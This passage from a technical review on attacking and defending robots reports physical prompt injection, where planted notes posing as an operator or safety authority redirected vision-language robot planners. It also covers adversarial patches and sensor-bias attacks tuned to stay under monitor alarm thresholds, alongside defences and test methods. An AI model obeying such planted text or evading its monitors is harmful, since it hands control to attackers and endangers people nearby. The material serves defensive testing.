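Success rates for individual notes varied widely around that average. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while those written as if they came from an operator, the control system or a safety authority succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. Some notes also transferred between models better than others. Two often worked on all three models, but another succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Qwen.

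The robot was easier to mislead when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule instead of naming one basket. The attack's success rate rose from 19% to 32% on GPT-4o and from 21% to 41% on Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that this happens because the note can overwrite a stated rule.

In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note when explaining its decision. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance mainly to its attending less to text. They also write that Qwen always complied when it mentioned a note, but their own figures show that it mentioned and rejected the note in about 345 trials and complied in 90. It therefore obeyed about a fifth of the notes it mentioned, compared with about three-quarters for GPT-4o.

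There is no comparable test for vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies vision-language models to hazard detection and safety manoeuvres at sea, so vessels that use them could have the same weakness. Distance would make it harder to exploit, because letters 500 metres away would have to be 7.5 metres tall to span 25 pixels of the same camera's image. A sign on a quay or lock gate, close to a docking vessel, is a more realistic concern.

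### Separating what a robot reads from what it obeys

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences. The first adds a warning to the prompt, telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene. The second uses a separate call to the same model to check whether the plan follows the operator's command. The third finds text in the image and covers it before the image reaches the planner. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded.

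| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences interfered with sorting when the note was harmless, but that task required no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that all three could hinder robots that need to read shelf or medicine labels, but they didn't measure how much. They also didn't test attacks adapted to the defences, such as text that the masking program misses but the model can still read.

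Chang and colleagues measured how defences against misleading text affect responses to helpful text, mainly in an image-editing program based on GPT-4o. With no defence, the program followed 8% of misleading texts and 56% of helpful ones, such as a copyright notice. A filter that removed all instructions reduced both figures to zero. A robot with an equivalent filter would ignore a "road closed" sign.

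Their own defence uses three model calls. The first lists all the text in the picture, the second judges whether that text is helpful or misleading, and the third makes the plan. The program then followed 1% of the misleading texts and 99% of the helpful ones. Across seven styles of text, it followed at most 5% of the misleading texts and at least 81% of the helpful ones. The results depend on the model, though. With DeepSeek, the weakest of seven models at heeding helpful text, the program followed only 38% of the helpful texts.

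There is less evidence for robots. Chang and colleagues tested household tasks on still pictures and then showed individual examples with a small arm, edited driving photographs and a drone landing. In one example, the arm heeded a handwritten warning about wet paint only with the defense in place. These examples show that the approach can work, but they don't measure how reliably it does.

If the judging step classifies a text as helpful, the planner drops the operator's instruction and acts on the sign alone, so one misjudgement gives the attacker full control of the plan. The defence is also slower because it makes three calls instead of one. It only decides which text the robot should obey, so it does little when the image itself is corrupted. Attacks using computed pixel noise still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time against it, compared with 3% to 8% after ordinary JPEG compression. A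 robot exposed to both signs and patches therefore needs a defence for each.

Liu and colleagues recommend labeling every piece of information with its source and limiting which actions each source can influence. For example, a sign might be allowed to slow or stop a robot, but not to give it a new destination. However, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that false but plausible warnings can keep a robot stopped. A rule against obeying signs also wouldn't catch a sign that misleads without giving an order, such as the lettering in the CHAI tracking test that made a false claim about what a civilian car was. The robot has to check the claim against something else, as Chang and colleagues' system did when it rejected a sign on a roof because there were people there.

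Another option is to accept only authenticated signs. Burbano and colleagues consider this workable only where the operator knows everyone who may give instructions, which excludes public streets and disaster zones. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that proof of origin doesn't guarantee the information is correct. A genuine sign may be out of date.

A warehouse is a closed setting, which allows better defences for a drone. The drone must read pallet labels, so it can't mask their text from the whole system. But a separate program could read the labels, accept only codes in the expected format and send them to the stock database. The route planner would receive images with the text covered, so the wording of a false label would never reach it.

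## Testing a robot and reading the result

Published success rates come from tests of other people's robots, often in simulation, so a team that owns a robot and controls a site should run its own test. Most of the procedure below applies to any environmental attack, and the main example is the warehouse drone flying past a patterned carton.

### What to write down before the first run

The team first defines the harmful outcome as something the robot does. For the drone, this could be coming within 30 cm of a rack, so that a test can end before contact. A wrong output from the camera model isn't enough. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts a system-level attack as successful only if the model's mistake makes the whole system fail. Wang and colleagues found that, before their stop-sign study, research on hiding objects from driving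 software had judged every attack by missed detections alone.

The plan also states what the attacker knows about the model, whether they can photograph the site, and how many attempts they get. Starting with full knowledge of the model (white-box access) makes sense because the team has its own model. If a competent attack fails even then, weaker attackers are less of a worry. If it succeeds, the team repeats the test with a pattern computed on a substitute model to see what an outsider could do.

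*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their training, describes a protocol for comparing control policies that also suits attack tests. The experimenters write the success criteria before the run, have someone else score the results, and alternate the policies within one session without knowing which one is running. In an attack test, alternating the conditions keeps a fading battery or changing daylight from affecting only one condition. The team also needs a rule for scoring runs that the operator stops early, because counting them as safe would make a dangerous attack look harmless if the operator is cautious.

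### Four stages

| Stage | What the team does | Result that justifies the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal operation | Runs the task with nothing added, in the usual range of light and loads | The failure rate is steady, and low enough for an attack to stand out |
| 2. Recorded data | Adds the pattern, and then a plain panel, to recorded images | The pattern causes a larger error than the panel, and the error lasts long enough to matter or always points the same way |
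| 3. Closed-loop simulation | Runs the robot's own software in a simulator | The harmful outcome happens more often with the pattern than with the panel |
| 4. Physical test | Shows the printed pattern to a stationary camera, then runs the robot slowly, then faster | At each speed, the stop control works and the robot moves roughly as the simulation predicted |

In stage 2, "long enough" means long enough to use up the robot's margin in the critical-duration calculation. A small error that is always in the same direction also justifies a simulation, because recorded images can't show whether the error would build up.

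The simulator should first reproduce the normal failure rate from stage 1. That may not be enough, because simulators often idealise vision, motion, communication delays and safety stops, as Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of robot security. So even if the simulated robot stays safe, the team should still show the printed pattern to a stationary camera, which is cheap and carries little risk.

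For dangerous physical tests, the same survey recommends safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. The team should test the emergency stop before putting up any pattern. It could also replace the racks with foam, or carry the drone by hand at first, as in *FlyTrap*.

Low speed makes a physical test safer but harder to interpret. A slow drone has more time to correct an error, but it also keeps the pattern in view for longer, so a slow run can understate or overstate the danger. The team should record the size and duration of the error and use the simulator to estimate its effect at full speed. An outside camera or a laser rangefinder should measure the drone's real position, because the attack may have corrupted the drone's own estimate.

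A test report should list which controls the software operated. The *SoK* on AI security in autonomous driving includes vehicle tests in which the software only steers, and these tests can't show whether the car would have braked.

Broadcasting false satellite signals is illegal in many countries without permission and could mislead nearby aircraft or ships, so the team can simulate this radio attack by feeding false positions into the robot's software. This test shows how the robot would respond, but not whether a transmitter could produce those positions.

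### Three conditions, and an example with an arm

At every stage after the first, the team compares three conditions: no added object, a harmless object and the attack. The harmless object should have the same size, material and mounting as the patch and sit in the same place. A random print in similar colours is a useful extra control, since a robot may react to any busy pattern.

The controls have to cover the same tasks as the attack. In Liu and colleagues' simulated tests of patches placed under objects, a random patch lowered the success rate of one policy, π0, only from 93% to 91% on tasks about spatial relations, but the same patch lowered it from 85% to 44% on longer tasks.

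Suppose a learned policy runs an arm that sorts parcels. A run fails if the parcel isn't in the right bin after a minute. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| No added object | 12 of 100 |
| Plain panel | 22 of 100 |
| Adversarial patch | 30 of 100 |

The net success rate is the attack success rate minus the failure rate with the harmless object:

$$30\% - 22\% = 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

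Compared with an empty table, the patch seems to add 18 points, but a plain panel accounts for 10 of them. In a published example, Han and colleagues found in simulation that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary-looking patch and 39.3% with an older attack used for comparison. The older attack seems to add almost 16 points compared with no patch, but its net success rate, measured against the ordinary-looking patch, was slightly below zero.

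The 22% result is still evidence of a weakness. The team may want to fix it first, because anyone can leave a panel on a table without knowing anything about the model.

### How many trials, and what counts as one

With 100 independent trials per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −4 to +20 points, so the example doesn't show that the pattern had any effect.

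Detecting a small difference takes many trials. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a robot simulation benchmark, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 points either way after 10 trials and 10 points after 100. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By the same calculation, the arm example needs about 470 trials per condition. Few teams can run that many on physical robots, so it makes sense to look for small effects in simulation and use physical runs to check large ones.

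A sequential test can reduce the number of trials needed by checking the results so far against a stopping rule chosen in advance. *Physical AI* cites one that reduced the number by up to 32%. Without a rule like this, stopping whenever the results look convincing makes false positives more likely.

All these figures assume independent trials, and frames from one run are not independent. A drone that passes a carton in 10 seconds records 300 frames at 30 frames per second, but the carton, the light and the flight path hardly change between them. If the pattern works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

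$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

where $k$ is the number of runs, $m$ the number of frames in each, and $r$ the correlation between results in the same run, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Ten runs of 300 frames with $r = 0.5$ give 3,000 frames but only about 20 effective trials. A faster camera wouldn't help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $k/r$, which is also 20 here.

The harmful outcome happens at most once per run, so the run is usually the right unit to count. This also applies when a robot does several jobs in a row. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, treats the whole run as the unit because each job starts from the state that the previous one left behind. Reifschneider built several simulated boat attacks from each recorded trip, but counted trips rather than attacks when calculating the confidence intervals.

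The unit to count also depends on the claim. A hundred flights past one carton support a conclusion about that carton, but for a conclusion about cartons in general, the number of different cartons matters more than the number of flights.

### When the attack never succeeds

If an attack has a true success rate $p$, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

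$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 21 trials, this gives 13.3%, the bound that Shrestha and colleagues reported for their printed decals. Counting only their seven camera positions as independent trials raises the bound to 34.8%. The bound falls below 5% after 59 trials without a success and below 1% after 299.

Whether 13.3% is acceptable depends on how many chances the attacker gets. If the drone flies past a carton on the rack 20 times, and each pass carries an independent 13.3% risk, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 94%.

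A null result can also mean that the attack was badly made. In a simulated white-box test by Shrestha and colleagues, an adversarial decal succeeded against one segmentation model only 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary decal. The optimisation had gone wrong, and its error measure had risen when it should have fallen. After they changed the method, the success rate was 5.9%, so the first result had not shown that the model was immune. A team should therefore show that its pattern works under easier conditions, such as close to the camera or in a digital image, before it concludes from a failed attack that the robot is resistant.

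### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence with an old pattern shows only that it stops attackers who don't know about the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires testers to build the attack after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it, and to build a new attack if the defence changes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test with an unaware attacker as only a sanity check. According to the same paper, an attack designed around the defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it, so if the two do equally well, the designed attack is probably weak.

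Results for printed clothing show how much a defence's score depends on whether the attack was designed to beat it. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), a defence scored 100% on videos of people in adversarial clothes, but the clothes were designed to fool detectors with no defence. The paper calls this a weaker but more realistic setting. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested a range of other defences digitally. For two that resisted the original pattern, the researchers optimised a new one with the defence running. Every defended detector then scored below 7 out of 100 for finding people.

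The same problem affects defences against written instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns language models rather than robots, notes that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt to the defence.

The team gives the testers a full description of the defence and a fixed amount of time, and reports both. The testers should try several attacks from each starting position. Suppose one attack works from five of ten positions and another works from the other five. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds from all ten. For a fair comparison, the plain panel should get the same number of attempts from each position.

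The testers should also try to set off the defence. If a harmless-looking object makes the drone stop every time, an attacker can halt the stock count without causing a crash. If the defence uses the same camera or model as the robot, one pattern might fool both.

### Figures to report for a defence

How often a defence detects patches is a poor measure on its own. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that one defence that did well on digital images did worse than many others on photographs of a printed patch. It found and removed the patch, but it also tended to mistake people for patches, so the detector missed the people.

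The team should report false alarms per flight or per shift, both in normal operation and with a plain panel in view. At one false stop per 100 flights, a drone that makes 40 flights a night would stop without cause about once every two and a half nights.

**Delay** has two parts. One is the time from the start of the error until the robot reaches its safe state, which has to be shorter than the time the error would take to cause harm. The other is any time the defence adds to every control cycle, which slows the robot even when nobody is attacking it.

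**Lost task performance** is the drop in completed tasks that a defence causes when there is no attack. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a defence can reach almost zero attack success by always refusing to act, which makes the robot useless. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports both this drop and how much the defence helps under attack. Under one patch attack in simulation, OpenVLA completed 0% to 7% of its tasks without the defence and 42% to 73% with it, depending on the type of task. Without an attack, the defence changed the success rate by at most 3 percentage points.

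The **physical outcome** is how often the named harm occurs with and without the defence, and the team should measure it with the plain panel too. Suppose a defence for the sorting arm reduces failures with the patch from 30% to 20%, and failures with the panel from 22% to 12%. This 10-point improvement is useful, but the net success rate (patch failures minus panel failures) is still 8 points. The defence helps the arm handle unfamiliar objects but doesn't reduce the extra failures caused by the pattern. The team should also record how often the robot resumes its task safely after an alarm.

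### Errors that mislead most often

- **Counting any detection loss as control of the robot.** A missed object, a wrong movement and the movement the attacker wanted are three different results. Liu and colleagues' survey recommends separate success rates for the plan and for the final physical state. If the attacker's goal appears in 40 of 100 plans but the robot carries it out in 10 runs, the second figure measures control.
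- **Treating every failure as the attacker's work.** In Han and colleagues' simulations, OpenVLA failed between 12% and 46% of its tasks with no patch present, depending on the type of task. Bad weather can have the same effect outdoors, so each condition needs its own runs in that weather.
- **Scoring the attack where the robot had already failed.** If the camera can't find an object even without the patch, nothing is left to attack. Shrestha and colleagues leave such cases out, and call the success rate undefined, not zero, when no others remain.
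- **Reporting the best of many patterns.** If a team tries 20 patterns on a few flights each, one of them may look strong by luck. The winner needs a new set of flights, and only those should count towards its success rate.

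## Choosing defences for each kind of robot

Once tests show which attacks work on a robot, the team can decide where to stop them. It can keep the attack out of the scene, make the vision model harder to fool, compare the camera with another sensor, check whether the robot moves as commanded, or limit the robot's motion so that a wrong movement does less harm. Motion limits work against the widest range of attacks, but they act last, when little time remains.

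### Controlling the scene

The cheapest defence is to keep patterns, lights and transmitters away from the robot. Warehouse staff can photograph cartons on arrival and cover unusual prints with plain wrap. This adds no weight, power use or delay to the robot, but it takes labour. If staff flag 2% of 500 cartons a day, they must check ten by hand.

The operator can also defend a robot by changing its viewpoint. In simulation, flying a drone higher made the roof decals described earlier nearly useless. This needs no new equipment, but the drone sees its targets in less detail.

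Scene control does not protect against false satellite signals sent from outside the site or anything done by people who are allowed in. On a public road or open water, the operator controls almost nothing beyond a landing pad or a berth.

### Hardening the model and removing patches

Developers can harden a model by adding attacked images with correct labels to its training data. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that this adds little overhead while the robot is running. However, attacks at a real site may differ from those in training, and the owner of a closed commercial model may have no way to retrain it. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence of this kind for learned policies, which retrains the image network to give similar internal values for a clean image and a copy with an adversarial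 patch added. They report that it reduces the failures caused by their own patch attack.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and cleans the image while the robot works. Its software looks for regions that hold the policy's attention for a long time, after discounting attention that the arm's known position explains. It then tries different edits on each region, such as greying it out. It accepts an edit only if the region loses attention and a different kind of edit has a similar effect on the rest of the image. As the arm moves, the software checks whether the edit still helps.

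Under one patch attack in simulation, OpenVLA completed none of its tasks without a defence, 53% with this defence and 41% with an older patch remover. Across four attacks, it completed 38% to 55% of its tasks with this defence, so it still failed about half. The paper also reports success on 95% of tasks, but that figure is a poor guide to reliability because it counts any task the robot completes at least once. All four attack methods predate the defence, so these results don't show how it would handle a patch designed to avoid holding the policy's attention.

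The defence's main drawback is delay. It takes 0.55 seconds per control step on average, compared with about 2.4 seconds for the older remover. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 14 cm in 0.55 seconds, nearly three times the 5 cm clearance in the earlier timing example. The arm would have to pause for each decision or move much more slowly.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's output. One common method masks the image in many positions, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, and compares the outputs. This requires running the model many times for every image. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence for vision-language-action models. A proof about one image doesn't necessarily cover a whole movement, and Liu and colleagues list extending proofs to whole movements as an open problem.

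Hardening does nothing against an attack that leaves the image accurate, such as packing a carton with its weight off centre. It also won't stop a robot from obeying a sign it reads correctly. Preventing that requires separating the text a robot reads from the commands it follows.

### Comparing independent sensors

A cross-sensor check catches a false object that only one sensor detects. The DFCR system of Walter and colleagues does this for vessels, and the class and motion check for boats compares a camera label with a radar track. These checks miss an attack that makes both sensors agree. When the sensors disagree, the software may not be able to tell which is wrong.

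A ship or car can easily carry the weight of another radar, but even a light sensor matters on a small drone. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover rises roughly in proportion to weight^1.5. Adding a 50-gram sensor to a 250-gram drone therefore raises hovering power by about 31%, before counting the power the sensor itself uses. On a 2 kg drone, the same sensor raises it by about 4%.

A robot arm already has suitable sensors in its joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses them to check whether the policy perceives the arm in the right place. The paper reports that patches that work across many tasks make the image network either detect a phantom second robot or miss the real one.

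The software calculates where the arm should appear in the image from the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's position. It then examines the network's internal values to find which parts of the image look like the robot to the network. The mismatch is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k d_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the robot-like response in image region $k$, and $d_k$ is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the arm should be. If 90% of the response lies on the arm and 10% on a patch 100 pixels away, $D$ is 32 pixels. If the patch attracts half the response, $D$ is 71. Above a set threshold, the software masks the regions that contribute most to the mismatch until $D$ falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit on masking.

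The tests also included two attacks built with knowledge of the defence. One preserved the network's view of the robot, and the other was designed to keep $D$ small. Both changes made the attack less effective, which suggests that an attacker has to give up some disruption to avoid detection. This is encouraging, but an outside team might find a better attack.

The check needs no extra hardware or training, but it needs access to the policy's internal values and a calibrated camera. Knocking the camera could cause false alarms. The check could also miss a patch that disturbs only the policy's view of the target object, because it tests only the view of the arm.

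### Monitoring physical behaviour

Physical monitoring uses the fact that a robot can't move in just any way. The software predicts the next sensor reading from its last estimate and the commands it sent to the motors. The residual is the difference between measurement and prediction:

$$r_t = z_t - \hat{z}_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the measured state at time $t$ and $\hat{z}_t$ is the predicted state. The monitor raises an alarm when the size of $r_t$ stays above a threshold $\tau$ for several updates, so a single noisy reading doesn't trigger it.

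Suppose the warehouse drone gets ten position readings a second from its camera, and an alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 0.5 metres for three updates in a row. After each reading, the software moves its position estimate a fraction $K = 0.2$ of the way from the prediction to the measurement. If a patterned carton makes the measured position jump by 2 metres, the next three residuals are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.3 metres, so the alarm sounds after 0.3 seconds.

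A slow bias can stay below the threshold indefinitely, because each prediction starts from an estimate that has already absorbed most of the earlier error. If the false position shifts by $s$ at each update, the residual levels off at

$$r = \frac{s}{K}$$

A drift of 0.1 m/s is 0.01 metres per update, so the residual levels off at 0.05 metres, a tenth of the threshold. After about 10 seconds the drone has moved a metre sideways and hit the rack without triggering an alarm. With these settings, the monitor would miss any steady drift slower than 1 m/s.

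A running total of the residuals, known as CUSUM, catches some of these attacks:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b)$$

Here $b$ is an allowance for ordinary noise, and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The table uses $b = 0.04$ metres and $h = 1$ metre, and leaves out noise.

| False position | Residual | Simple threshold | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 2 m | 2.0 m, then shrinking | Alarm after 0.3 s | Alarm after 0.1 s |
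| Drift of 0.1 m/s | Levels off at 0.05 m | No alarm | Alarm after 11 s, with the drone 1.1 m off course |
| Drift of 0.05 m/s | Levels off at 0.025 m | No alarm | No alarm, with the drone 3 m off course after a minute |

Lowering $b$ would catch the slowest drift but cause more false alarms. Wind adds to the false alarms because it moves the drone in ways that can't be predicted from its commands. Dash and colleagues tested three monitors on simulated drones in a 15 km/h wind with no attack, and the monitors raised false alarms in 15% to 20% of missions. At that rate, a drone making 40 flights a day in that wind would have false alarms on six to eight of them.

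A 2017 monitor for ground robots by Guo and colleagues did much better. It compares several hypotheses about which sensors are reliable and selects the one that best fits the robot's commands. This avoids a weakness of majority voting, which flags the one correct sensor as faulty if an attacker falsifies the other two in the same way. In 20 experiments on a small robot, the rates of false alarms and missed attacks both averaged below 1%, and the average delay was at most 0.40 seconds. The method needed at least one of the three sensors to be intact. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because a drone in wind moves far less predictably than a small robot on wheels.

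### Staying below the alarm, and the replies

*Out of Control* (2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, is about attackers who know how such a monitor works. According to Dash and colleagues, these attackers can keep each false reading too small to trigger an alarm and still cause serious disruption over a long period.

One defence is a monitor that keeps running totals of sensor error. On four real and two simulated vehicles, Dash and colleagues found that such a monitor caught a constant bias on every sensor in under 3.3 seconds. When they falsified only the satellite position, detection took up to 15 to 18 seconds.

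Their own system, DeLorean, allows for that delay. It stores the vehicle's recent states in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds. After an alarm, it discards the current block, which the attack may have corrupted, and starts recovery from the one before.

In tests on a simulated drone, three attacks varied the bias to avoid detection. The monitor caught a random bias within one block. A gradually growing bias went undetected for about 15 seconds, corrupted the stored states and moved the drone 3.28 metres off its path. The monitor missed an intermittent bias, which moved the drone 2.1 metres. The drone recovered in all three tests.

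These responses limit the damage but don't prevent evasion. An error of 2 or 3 metres may not matter in open air, where it is less than the usual error of satellite positioning, but it would make the warehouse drone hit a rack. In the warehouse, the operator could add a reference that attackers can't easily reach, such as markers on the ceiling. If the drone passes a marker every 10 seconds, a drift of 0.05 m/s can't build up to more than half a metre.

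### Recovery after an alarm

Older recovery methods ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on a model of the drone's motion. Dash and colleagues tried one on a real drone that was receiving a false satellite position and false accelerometer readings. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres but reached 18, and later landed 15 metres from its destination.

DeLorean first identifies which sensors are under attack by checking several successive states for changes larger than the median in normal flight plus three standard deviations. It then keeps using the intact sensors and estimates only the missing values, by running the motion model forward from the last trusted state. In a similar flight, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during take-off and landed at its destination, although the second attack was 10 seconds shorter. The diagnosis also rejected most false alarms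 in wind, leaving one false alarm in 20 missions.

The table shows the share of simulated missions completed. The first method uses a learned model of the vehicle to correct the motor commands.

| Types of sensor falsified | Learned correction | Ignoring every sensor | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

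With DeLorean, three real drones and a rover completed every mission when up to three types of sensor were falsified, and 80% of missions when all five were. None of the vehicles crashed.

These are good results for open-air flight, but they depend on favourable conditions. The researchers added false values in software, left obstacles out of the vehicle's path and counted a mission as successful if it ended within 10 metres of the destination. Each attack also had a range of 200 metres, so the vehicle could leave the affected area. A drone in a warehouse may never get out of range, and one that stops 10 metres from its destination could be several aisles away.

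DeLorean adds no weight. It uses about half a megabyte of memory and increases processor time by 5.5% to 9.2%. Under attack, battery use rises by 14% to 22%, mainly because the motors run for longer. If a normal flight uses 85% of the battery, a 22% increase would bring that to 104%, and the drone would run out of power before landing.

ARMOR (Dash and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the flight controller to tolerate false readings. During training in a simulator, a "teacher" network receives the drone's state and the details of each attack, including which sensor is wrong and by how much. It summarizes these as 20 numbers, and the controller learns to fly from them. A "student" network then learns to produce the same summary from the last 200 sensor readings alone. Only the student and the controller run on the drone.

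With ARMOR, the simulated drone completed 83% to 94% of its missions without crashing across attacks on five sensors, a modest gain over the 78% to 92% with ordinary adversarial training. The gain was larger under a slow bias in satellite positioning, where ARMOR completed 81% of missions and adversarial training 63%. When the researchers trained ARMOR on attacks on one sensor and tested it on attacks on another, it completed 60% to 70%. It completed 50% to 55% when two sensors were attacked and neither had been attacked in training.

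All of this evidence comes from one simulated quadcopter. The slow attacks followed fixed ramps and steps, so they don't show what an attacker could do by designing the bias to evade ARMOR.

### Limits on speed, force and area

The team can calculate a **speed limit** from the robot's clearance. If detection and reaction take $t$ seconds in total and the robot then brakes at a constant rate $a$, the highest speed that keeps it within clearance $c$ is

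$$v_{\max} = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2c}{a}} - t\right)$$

The cases below reuse the earlier illustrative figures for clearance and braking. The speed is the one towards the hazard.

| Robot | Clearance and braking | Time to detect and react | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, fast check | 5 cm, 2.5 m/s² | 0.05 s | 0.39 m/s |
| Arm, check that takes 0.55 s | 5 cm, 2.5 m/s² | 0.6 s | 0.08 m/s |
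| Warehouse drone, sudden jump | 1 m, 5 m/s² | 0.4 s | 1.7 m/s |
| Warehouse drone, slow drift | 1 m, 5 m/s² | 11.3 s | 0.09 m/s |

The speed a robot loses to a slow defence can therefore matter more than the computing power the defence uses. The last row also shows why a speed limit is a poor defence against slow drift. The drone would have to move sideways at less than 0.09 m/s, which would make it hard to fly in an aisle with any moving air.

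**Force limits** act after contact. They suit arms that work near people, but they don't help with a sharp tool or a misplaced line of glue. A limit set too low will also interrupt jobs that need firm pressure. Lower speed helps too, because impact energy rises with the square of speed. Ten kilograms of moving parts carry 5 joules at 1 m/s and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s.

An **area limit** is only as reliable as the position the robot uses to enforce it. An arm gets its position from its joint sensors, so a patch on the table can't move the boundary. If a drone or ship checks the boundary by satellite, a false satellite position defeats the limit, as with the drifting ship described earlier. A net, a tether or a distance sensor facing the hazard offers better protection.

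A controller that the vision model can't change should enforce the limits. The limits cause few false alarms if the team sets them outside the range of normal work, but they miss any harmful movement inside the permitted range.

### What a safe state requires

A **car** can brake to a stop, and its brakes then hold it in place. But braking from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 150 metres, and the car has to steer throughout, possibly using inputs that can no longer be trusted. A stopped car on a fast road is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

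**Robot arms** usually stop within centimetres, but stopping can cause harm. If cutting the power opens the gripper, the arm drops its load. If the brakes lock while someone is caught between the arm and a fixture, the arm keeps them trapped. The assessor should check that the gripper stays closed without power and that people nearby can release the arm by hand.

A multirotor **drone** has no passive safe state in the air. If it stops using its camera and satellite position, it can hold its place only briefly with its IMU, because an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² moves it 2.5 metres in 10 seconds. Landing the warehouse drone from 3 metres at 1 m/s takes 3 seconds, so the same error moves it about 23 cm. Outdoors, a descent from 50 metres at 2 m/s takes 25 seconds and allows 16 metres of drift, plus any effect of the wind. Landing straight down is sensible indoors over a clear floor, but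 an outdoor drone may do better to use its intact sensors to reach a landing place chosen in advance. Neither option is dependable if the IMU is giving false readings.

A **vessel** that cuts its engine at 5 m/s and decelerates at 0.05 m/s² travels 250 metres before losing its speed through the water. A current of 0.5 m/s then carries it 900 metres in half an hour. The rudder also needs water flowing past it, so a ship that slows too much can't steer. If the vessel has room to manoeuvre, it is usually safer to slow to a speed that still allows steering, follow a compass heading away from charted hazards and call a remote operator.

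An attacker may want to trigger the safe state. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes one attack that freezes a learned policy and another that repeatedly stops a robot controlled by a language model. The team therefore needs a rule for restarting the robot that doesn't rely only on the suspect sensor.

### Choices for each robot

The table gives starting points for robots at typical sites, based on judgement rather than test results. The first defence is the one to put in place first, and the last must still work when the others have failed.

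| Robot | First defence | Second defence | Last defence | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Check camera detections against lidar or radar | Check motion against wheel sensors and the IMU | Slow down in lane and stop | The owner can't control the road, but the car can carry extra sensors and its brakes hold it still |
| Outdoor drone | Monitor motion with a running total, and diagnose the faulty sensor | Check satellite position against the camera, and keep away from people and surfaces | Continue on intact sensors to a landing place chosen in advance | Monitoring adds no weight, and distance weakens patches and lights; landing immediately may be unsafe |
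| Warehouse drone | Check cartons and control access to the aisles | Correct the position with ceiling markers | Fly slowly and land straight down | A slow drift can reach a rack before the alarm, but the floor is close and the site can keep it clear |
| Vessel | Check position and contacts against radar and charted depth | Monitor slow drift, and add clearance where no check works | Slow down but keep steering, on a compass heading away from hazards | A ship has time and room for sensors, but stopping the engine leaves it drifting |
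| Learning-driven arm | Set speed, force and area limits outside the policy | Compare the camera's view of the arm with the joint sensors | Stop with the gripper closed, and allow release by hand | Current patch defences still leave many failed tasks, while joint sensors can enforce limits that a patch can't move |
| Assembly-line arm | Control parts, fixtures and access to the controller | Touch a fixed reference point, and measure the finished work | Stop when force exceeds the limit, then inspect recent products | The site controls most inputs, but a small position error can spoil products without triggering a safety stop |
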